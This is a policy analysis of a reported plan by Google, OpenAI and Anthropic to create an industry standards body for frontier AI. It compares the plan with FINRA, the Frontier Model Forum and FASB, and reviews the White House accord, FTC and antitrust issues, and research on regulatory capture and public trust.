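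The companies had wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version stalled because a draft executive order lacked enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

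These details come from unnamed people who spoke to one publication. If they are right, the labs were not trying to escape supervision, and their plan was not defeated by an impartial party who thought them biased. Meta and Nvidia both had a commercial interest, since Meta builds competing models and Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down.

### What the authority would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and run a system for certifying auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Finally, it would set its own standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need an evaluation. This last task could matter most, because it determines who bears the burden of the rules.

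The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to supplement its tests. They had not agreed how to divide the work.

Judging by the names under discussion, the companies seem to have wanted leaders whom both American parties could accept. The candidates included Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific advisers, the group considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who has worked with CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached some of these people, and 李 notes that some may no longer have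 been in the running.

A well-known outsider might make SAFA look more neutral without making it more independent, since the labs would still choose and presumably pay that person. Barnes would have a more specific conflict of interest, because SAFA would certify auditors and METR is one of the best-known candidates for certification. She would have to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

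SAFA was probably still only a plan in early December. The companies' target date had not passed, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reviewed what the labs had done since September without mentioning a launch. It listed the White House accord and several essays by the labs' leaders, and found "no new laws, no real enforcement". The article is short and may have left things out, but a joint regulator opened by the three companies it covered would have been hard to overlook.

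### What the Frontier Model Forum already did

The companies already had an industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as setting capability thresholds and testing for biological dangers. It also set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research with philanthropic donors. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

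All of this helps companies that already want to cooperate. The Forum does not license auditors or punish a member that ignores its reports. SAFA's planners want a body that can implement its standards and perhaps take part directly in testing. They have also started with fewer companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum but are not among the three companies behind SAFA.

One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new institution. The Forum's record gives some support to that view. It existed throughout the period when the labs' frameworks diverged, and it did not produce a common threshold for unacceptable risk.

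### How FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its own members. FINRA is among the most powerful in the United States, mainly because of its legal backing. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the American public has to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. Members fund FINRA through fees based on things like their revenue, staff and trading.

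The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA. To propose a new rule, FINRA files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Most substantial rules need the SEC's approval. Others, including many changes to fees, take effect when FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. FINRA's by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

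Industry funding doesn't have to undermine a regulator, as long as companies can't threaten to withdraw it. A broker that stops paying FINRA's fees loses its right to operate, but a lab that disliked a SAFA decision could stop paying and go on selling its models.

Even with this supervision, a court has limited what FINRA may do alone. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered that Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage firm, be expelled for mistreating its customers. While Alpine's appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of continuing the misconduct and began a faster procedure that could have led to its immediate expulsion. Alpine sued, arguing that Congress could not give such power to a private body.

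The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that later ruled on Anthropic's blacklisting, partly agreed in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). It held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business before any public official had looked at the case, so a later victory would have been worth little. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and it did not abolish FINRA or stop the procedure from going ahead.

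The ruling would matter for AI if Congress gave a private body the power to keep a lab off the market. A public agency would probably have to be able to review the body's decision before it took effect. Anthropic's draft bill would avoid this problem because a judge would decide whether to block a model, though critics disliked the bill for other reasons. SAFA as planned would also avoid the problem, but only because the government would give SAFA no power.

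| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all firms that deal with the public | No legal duty to join; terms undecided |
| Money | Compulsory fees from members | Hassabis expected mostly industry money; no fees announced |
| Approval of rules | The SEC can approve, suspend or rewrite them | No government oversight |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
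| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not set out |
| Board | More outsiders than industry members | Not set out |

SAFA's planners have therefore borrowed the idea of an industry body that writes and enforces rules, but they have so far adopted little of what makes brokers obey FINRA. They could add some of it without a law by having the companies sign contracts to pay fees for several years, accept an outside majority on the board and submit to fines, though these would bind only the companies that chose to sign.

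### The White House accord

The White House got its own agreement from the labs five days after The Information's report. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, describes four layers of control for each company:

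1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work as intended and has any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
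4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The accord's later layers mostly check whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company with modest controls could pass. Both the accord and California's SB 53 set out a structure and leave the company to fill it in, but only SB 53 carries a fine.

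Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Agreements with CFIUS must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signers only "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company broke such a promise. The former negotiator found one firmer commitment, that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

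Because of that line, the accord could be a rival to SAFA or a way into it. Meta and Nvidia signed it, although their chief executives had reportedly helped to stop the supervised body. Under the accord, companies set standards jointly, with no supervisor and no penalty. This also counts against neutrality as the explanation for the White House's choices, since the administration left the standards to a group of companies with an obvious interest in them.

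Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its self-policing. Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has acted, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

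### Whether the FTC could enforce a broken promise

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to impose a penalty in some cases. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. No law had required those companies to make the promises, but their customers were entitled to rely on them.

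The accord's wording would be hard to enforce this way, because a company that says it believes something should happen has not told its customers that it does happen. The companies also say in the accord that they "are committed to doing this", which is stronger but still vague. The December promises would be easier to enforce. If a company told the public in January that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case, provided it could show that the claim mattered to customers.

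Even then, for a first deception of this kind, the commission usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. On this theory, it could punish a lab for lying about a safety standard but not for openly adopting a weak one.

A 2014 case shows how the FTC might treat a body like SAFA. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show they met its privacy standards, and it told the public that it checked each website every year. The FTC found that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe had also let some clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It settled for $200,000. The nonprofit part of the case is a rare example of a regulator acting against a standard-setter for appearing more disinterested than it was.

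FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson seems unlikely to be lenient with the labs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he has promised to enforce existing law strictly and has warned companies not to use safety to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". His agency had already begun the inquiry into AI companies that also includes METR.

### Rivals and open-weight developers

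On September 13, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

Cohere has its own interest here, and its safety framework scored lowest in SaferAI's comparison of 12 companies. But his complaint about the process is reasonable. Three companies were discussing how to judge everyone's models, and nobody had announced how a fourth could join. The three could address much of his complaint by publishing their drafts and letting other developers vote on them, even if everyone writing the standards still worked for an AI company.

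David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, focuses on cost. After Amodei published a second essay on November 30 asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments and audits, Sacks again called his ideas regulatory capture. He argued that a big lab with a single model family can absorb fixed costs that would ruin companies with many small custom models.

Suppose, for example, that a standard costs $500,000 for each model. A lab that earns $20 billion from one family of models would hardly notice the expense, while a firm that builds 200 custom models and earns $1 million from each would spend half its revenue on compliance. But this example assumes that the standard covers small custom models, and SAFA is supposed to deal with frontier ones. 李 reports that the planners did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models,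 though the standards could later apply to their models if those became capable enough.

Starting with the founders' own models makes it harder to argue that they designed SAFA to hold back small rivals. But it would give the founders the first say over rules that others may later have to follow, and over when they must start. It also leaves a safety gap. According to Axios, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and change, because users can remove the safeguards.

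Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for others to run, have a further reason for concern. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do none of these things once people have downloaded the model. A standard that required them would rule out open release, and labs that keep their best models on their own computers might not see that as a serious loss when they write the standard. The requirement could still be right for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because being unable to recall such a model is dangerous.

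AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, extends the argument to the White House accord, which says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. The newsletter argues that every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight of AI, so they would comply from the first day while smaller developers had to build all this from nothing. That is a fair prediction about costs if such a law covered smaller developers. As evidence of capture, however, it has the weakness that Carpenter and Moss identified in Stigler's method of inferring a purpose from who would benefit.

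### Self-regulation at home and abroad

Other critics would object even if SAFA admitted every developer. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Bill Gates also said in September that year that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan.

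Two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* describes it as a call to replace corporate self-regulation with binding international oversight by governments. An American industry body with a more balanced board would not satisfy that demand, because these governments want to make the rules themselves.

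The labs mostly reply that they want binding rules too. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and suggested letting the government block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Under their proposal, labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis supported a global pact proposed by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. At a Buckingham Palace reception on December 4, he said that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone".

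If the labs mean this, SAFA is a stopgap until governments act. Their record on particular bills gives some reason to doubt that they do, since Anthropic's draft would have allowed the government to block a model only in extreme circumstances. But even sincere labs would face a difficulty, because Khan and Sacks both distrust the labs' interest in the rules and want opposite remedies. A voluntary body confirms Khan's fear that companies will police themselves too gently, while a compulsory one confirms Sacks's fear that they will use the law against smaller competitors.

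### Antitrust

The labs' cooperation could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may write technical standards together, and courts normally weigh the benefits of a standard against any harm to competition. They are less lenient when one group of companies has manipulated the process.

The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association wrote an electrical code that many American governments adopted as law. When the association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The steel-pipe makers had followed the association's rules, but the court held that they could still be liable to a maker of plastic pipes. A formal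 procedure might therefore not protect SAFA's founders if they used it to shut out, say, open-weight models without a good technical reason.

An agreement to slow down would be much riskier than a shared test. Competitors who agree to delay products or make them less capable restrict what customers can buy. A good motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety and left that question to Congress. Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their damages, so subscribers to the labs' products could bring a case even if the government did not.

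AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

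The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson suggests. A lab that fears its rivals will overtake it during a pause can ask the government to make everyone pause or to let it agree on a pause with them, and either would solve its problem. But the exemption would let the companies set the terms, and a broad one could cover agreements that have little to do with safety. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only sharing test results and following a published pause rule, and if a public official could end it.

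Government supervision would have given SAFA some of this protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. Courts have treated FINRA's predecessor similarly in antitrust cases. The White House told the labs to agree on standards before it would do more, but without a supervisor their agreement is easier to attack in court. The labs can reduce this risk by limiting their agreement to testing methods and incident reports, and leaving pauses and limits on capability to Congress.

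### An early standard or none

The best argument for going ahead anyway is that the realistic alternative in late 2026 was no common American standard. Congress had passed no law, the state laws let each company write its own thresholds, and the labs were training more powerful models every few months. An imperfect standard would at least let outsiders compare companies. Some parts would also be easy to correct. If SAFA designed a poor incident report form, it could change the form a year later and still have a year of reports.

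Thresholds are harder to correct. Companies would plan their models around the first version, auditors would learn to test for it, and legislators might copy it into a statute as they did with the labs' safety frameworks. A weak threshold could last for years. It could also do harm sooner, if legislators decided that the labs had dealt with the problem. That would be less likely if SAFA's rules expired on a fixed date unless an outside body renewed them.

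FINRA's history is somewhat encouraging for the labs. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939 with voluntary membership, although members could give one another discounts that they had to refuse to other brokers. The industry ran the association for more than four decades before Congress required brokers to join in 1983. Throughout that time, though, the SEC could reject the association's rules and overturn its punishments.

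## What research finds about capture, trust and neutrality

Critics have accused the labs of regulatory capture both for supporting strict rules and for weakening them. Two research teams have studied capture more systematically, one by asking policy experts how AI companies influence American policy and the other by looking for signs of influence in news reports. Other researchers have used surveys and experiments to find out who the public wants to write the rules and what makes people accept a rule-maker.

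### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, and people from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people at European organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

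The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports these as the most common answers:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials, meet them privately and speak at hearings |
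| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers who may then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Release favourable information and hold back the rest |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for articles and events, or win over journalists |

A company can set the agenda, for example, by persuading officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China. It can also publish a standard before anyone else does. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy as an example, and some of the experts worried that such announcements would set "the agenda for regulation". That was a good forecast, since California made safety frameworks compulsory more than a year and a half later. But the researchers add that setting the agenda in this way isn't always harmful.

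The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its own practices written into law because it would not have to spend more on compliance, while its competitors would have to meet the same standard. This could describe SB 53, although that law lets each company choose its own thresholds.

Most of the experts worried more that companies would get weak rules or none than that companies would use AI policy against competitors, which is what David Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing. Only three discussed the second possibility, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially, which is no longer a good reason, given Anthropic's valuation. The other, an economist, said that barriers to entry hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because so few companies could afford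 to compete anyway.

None of the six channels requires an official to believe that a company is neutral. The former staffer recalled a hearing where former senior officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress useful information about preventing crime, mixed with points that suited the exchange. A legislator can see such a witness's interest and still need the information.

This supports the view that the labs' authority comes from expertise, but companies can also increase their advantage by withholding information from others. Some of the experts complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. If officials rely on a lab because it alone knows how its model works, the lab has a reason to withhold that knowledge.

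Experts without ties to the labs seem to be scarce in universities too. An AI ethics researcher described being in a small group at an academic conference where everyone was very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list may have prompted some of their answers. More importantly, most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The experts as a group also named 14 goals for regulation. If experts can't agree on what the public interest requires, it is hard to show that a policy has moved away from it.

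### Looking for capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, took a broader approach. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to companies they regulated;
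- market influence, such as companies setting standards in a consortium that leaves others out;
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring existing laws or misrepresenting what they require;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as advertising campaigns, research funding and empty claims to be ethical.

The researchers chose 25 of the articles at random from 100 that colleagues had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters. The articles appeared between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then agreed on a final list of mechanisms.

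The researchers found 249 instances. The ten most common mechanisms accounted for half of these, and all ten fell into the categories of public debate, elusion of law or direct influence. In 49 articles, the researchers also found a story that justified the companies' position. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

The two sets of articles gave very different pictures:

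| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no sign of capture | 0 | 11 |

The forum articles contain more because researchers interested in capture had collected them. Lobbying may be common despite its low Reuters figure, since Wei's experts put it near the top of their list and a successful private meeting may never reach the news. A copyright lawsuit is public from the start, which may partly explain why elusion of law ranks so high. The counts depend heavily on what journalists can see and choose to report.

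The categories were also hard to apply. The two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their answers, and had none in common for 35. They dropped any mechanism they could not agree on, so the final figures are more reliable than the initial disagreement suggests. Some categories, such as "government adopting industry framing", still assume part of what a critic would need to prove. An official who says that a rule would hurt competitiveness may have got the idea from a lobbyist, or may have believed it for years.

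Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure how far capture has occurred or whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Yet in their conclusion they describe the findings as showing "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. The study shows that news reports describe many kinds of influence, and its list could help other researchers know what to look for, but it can't establish that a particular rule would have been better without that influence.

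Wei's interviews can't show this either. A researcher would have to follow one rule, such as the EU's code of practice, through its drafts and find out who asked for each change and when. Records of the private meetings would be the hardest to get.

### Whom the public wants to write the rules

An early survey of 2,000 Americans, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that trust varied greatly between organisations. The military was near the top, trusted by 49 per cent. Scientific organisations, technology companies and intelligence agencies came next, ahead of the federal and state governments and the United Nations. Facebook, which was listed separately from the other technology companies, came last.

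Facebook and Google both sold advertising, so commercial interest alone can't explain why people trusted Facebook so much less. Facebook had recently been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data. The more plausible version of the neutrality claim would predict this gap in trust, since people tolerated companies' known interests but not a company they had seen act badly. The gap would also fit a simpler explanation, that people distrust a company that has failed to protect them.

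In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a much larger and more recent study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked about rules rather than trust. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals with randomly combined features. The randomization lets researchers work out how much each feature affects people's choices.

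Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), in who developed them ("government authorities" or "technology firms"), and in whether the rules applied nationally or internationally.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but government proposals only about three points more often than those from technology firms. These gaps somewhat understate people's preferences, because the two proposals had the same author in about 43 per cent of pairs and the same purpose in a similar share. A rough correction suggests that people chose the government's proposal about 53 per cent of the time when the authors differed, and the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time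 when the purposes differed.

The purpose of a rule mattered roughly four times as much as who wrote it, and the effects of the features more or less add up. The average respondent would therefore probably prefer a safety rule written by technology firms to an innovation rule written by a government. This is encouraging for a lab that writes a strict rule, but less so for a lab suspected of presenting a lenient rule as a safety measure.

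The preference for government was also less consistent than the preference for safety. It appeared in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. It was clear for policing and warfare but not for the workplace. It was three to four points stronger for the second and third topics people saw than for the first, which suggests it was close to zero when they were first asked.

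A more basic limit for the neutrality claim is that the study's participants were not asked why they chose a government or a firm. Someone who preferred "government authorities" may have thought them more impartial, more accountable to voters, or better able to punish a company that breaks the rules. Participants also could not choose a standards body, a panel of scientists or a code that independent experts had drafted with the companies' help, which are the arrangements governments have actually been considering.

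### Impartial procedure or good results

Research on international organisations more directly addresses what makes people accept a rule-maker. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied what people learned about whether an organisation's policymaking procedures and results were democratic, technically competent and fair. Fair procedure is the closest of these to neutrality.

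Procedure, results and all three kinds of quality affected whether people thought the organisation legitimate. The researchers concluded that it would be a mistake to reduce legitimacy to any one of them. This counts against a strict version of the neutrality claim, in which impartiality is the one thing a rule-maker can't do without, and equally against the view that people care only about results.

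More of these qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security ones, and the fewest mattered for climate organisations. How people judge an AI rule-maker may likewise depend on whether they think of AI mainly as a product, a weapon or a danger to everyone. The labs and their critics have reason to argue over how AI is described, whatever the rules contain.

Earlier work had mostly looked at procedure and results, so Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Communication about Authority and Purpose* (2023) used a conjoint experiment to study an organisation's authority and purpose. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding on safety suggests that purpose was worth studying separately, since a rule's purpose had the largest effect in their AI experiment.

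Researchers could test the neutrality claim directly by giving everyone the same safety rule and varying what they learn about who wrote it. One group would read that a lab wrote the rule, and another that an independent body did. A third would read that the lab had raised a danger threshold just before releasing a product that would have crossed the old one. The researchers could also tell half of each group that the rule had prevented accidents. If people in the third group rejected the rule even after hearing that it worked, that would support the neutrality claim better than any case in this report can. If they accepted it, results would seem to matter more than neutrality.

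### Whether officials think like the public

Even a clear result from the public might not apply to the people who decide whether to adopt a lab's work. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with the rest of their sample. This elite group preferred government over technology firms more strongly than the others did, and preferred safety over innovation less strongly. Officials often have similar backgrounds, so they may lean the same way. But the group also includes professionals, such as well-paid dentists, who have never had to write a test for a dangerous AI model.

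That difference in responsibility probably matters more than the difference in background. A survey respondent can choose "government authorities" without asking whether the government has anyone who can do the work, but an official who turns down a lab's help has to find a replacement. The European Commission made this point when it kept AI providers on its standards committee. One of Wei's interviewees said governments are often very deferential to industry, especially when companies seem to agree among themselves.

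Officials in a democracy might still follow public opinion because they want to keep their jobs. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match people's preferences are more likely to last, although their survey didn't test this. American policy in 2026 has so far shown little sign of following public opinion. American respondents had some of the strongest preferences for safety, and they preferred government to technology firms, but nine months later the White House asked the companies to set standards among themselves.

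It would be better to study what officials do when a private standard-setter becomes more independent. American accounting has been an example of this for more than 50 years.

### How accountants replaced their own board

From 1959 the Accounting Principles Board, part of the accountants' professional institute, wrote the rules that American companies used to report their profits. Its members worked part-time and kept their jobs, many as partners in accounting firms whose clients had to follow the rules. They were experts, but critics doubted that they could vote against their clients' interests.

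The board's worst defeats were over a tax credit that Congress created in 1962 for companies that bought new equipment. A company could report the whole benefit as profit at once, or spread it over the years it used the equipment. The board told companies to spread it. Several of the largest accounting firms said they would not make their clients comply, and in January 1963 the SEC announced that it would accept either method. The board gave way, and when it tried again in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose.

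The institute then asked a group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to propose something better. The group proposed the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which took over in 1973. It had seven full-time, paid members who had to cut their ties with their former employers, and a separate foundation oversaw it. That December, the SEC said it would treat the new board's standards as authoritative.

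The change partly fits the neutrality claim. The profession thought its rule-maker needed more independence, and the government then gave the new board firmer support. But the old board had also been slow and understaffed, and the SEC and Congress had overruled it in its most important disputes. The reform addressed independence, capacity and official backing at about the same time, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

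Political challenges continued. In 1976 the staff of a Senate subcommittee accused the big accounting firms and their clients of dominating FASB as well, and recommended that the government write the standards itself. FASB responded partly by opening its meetings to the public. In 1978 the SEC refused to enforce a FASB standard on oil and gas companies, after smaller producers complained that it would make their profits look unstable.

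The longest dispute was over stock options, which let employees buy their company's shares at a fixed price. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the value of these options from their profits. Technology companies were among the fiercest opponents, because they paid many of their staff with options. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop the plan, and FASB settled for a standard that let companies disclose the cost in a note to their accounts instead.

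Ten years later FASB required the deduction after all. The House of Representatives voted to block most of the new rule, but the Senate did not take up the bill, and the rule took effect. FASB's members still had to cut their ties with former employers, as they had in 1994, and the arguments about accounting had barely changed. But Enron and WorldCom had collapsed after reporting false profits, and fewer politicians wanted to defend companies that made their profits look larger.

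Congress had also made FASB's income more secure in 2002 by requiring listed companies to pay for it. Before then, FASB had relied partly on voluntary contributions. The secure income may have helped FASB resist pressure over stock options, but the protection did not last. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee pressed FASB's chairman to relax the rules on how banks valued their assets, and FASB did so three weeks later.

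Independence therefore did not stop officials from overruling the accountants when enough powerful companies objected. It may have helped FASB survive those defeats, since the board it replaced lasted 14 years and FASB still writes the standards today. But FASB has had the SEC's formal backing for almost its whole existence, and no American lab or industry body has anything comparable for its AI safety rules.
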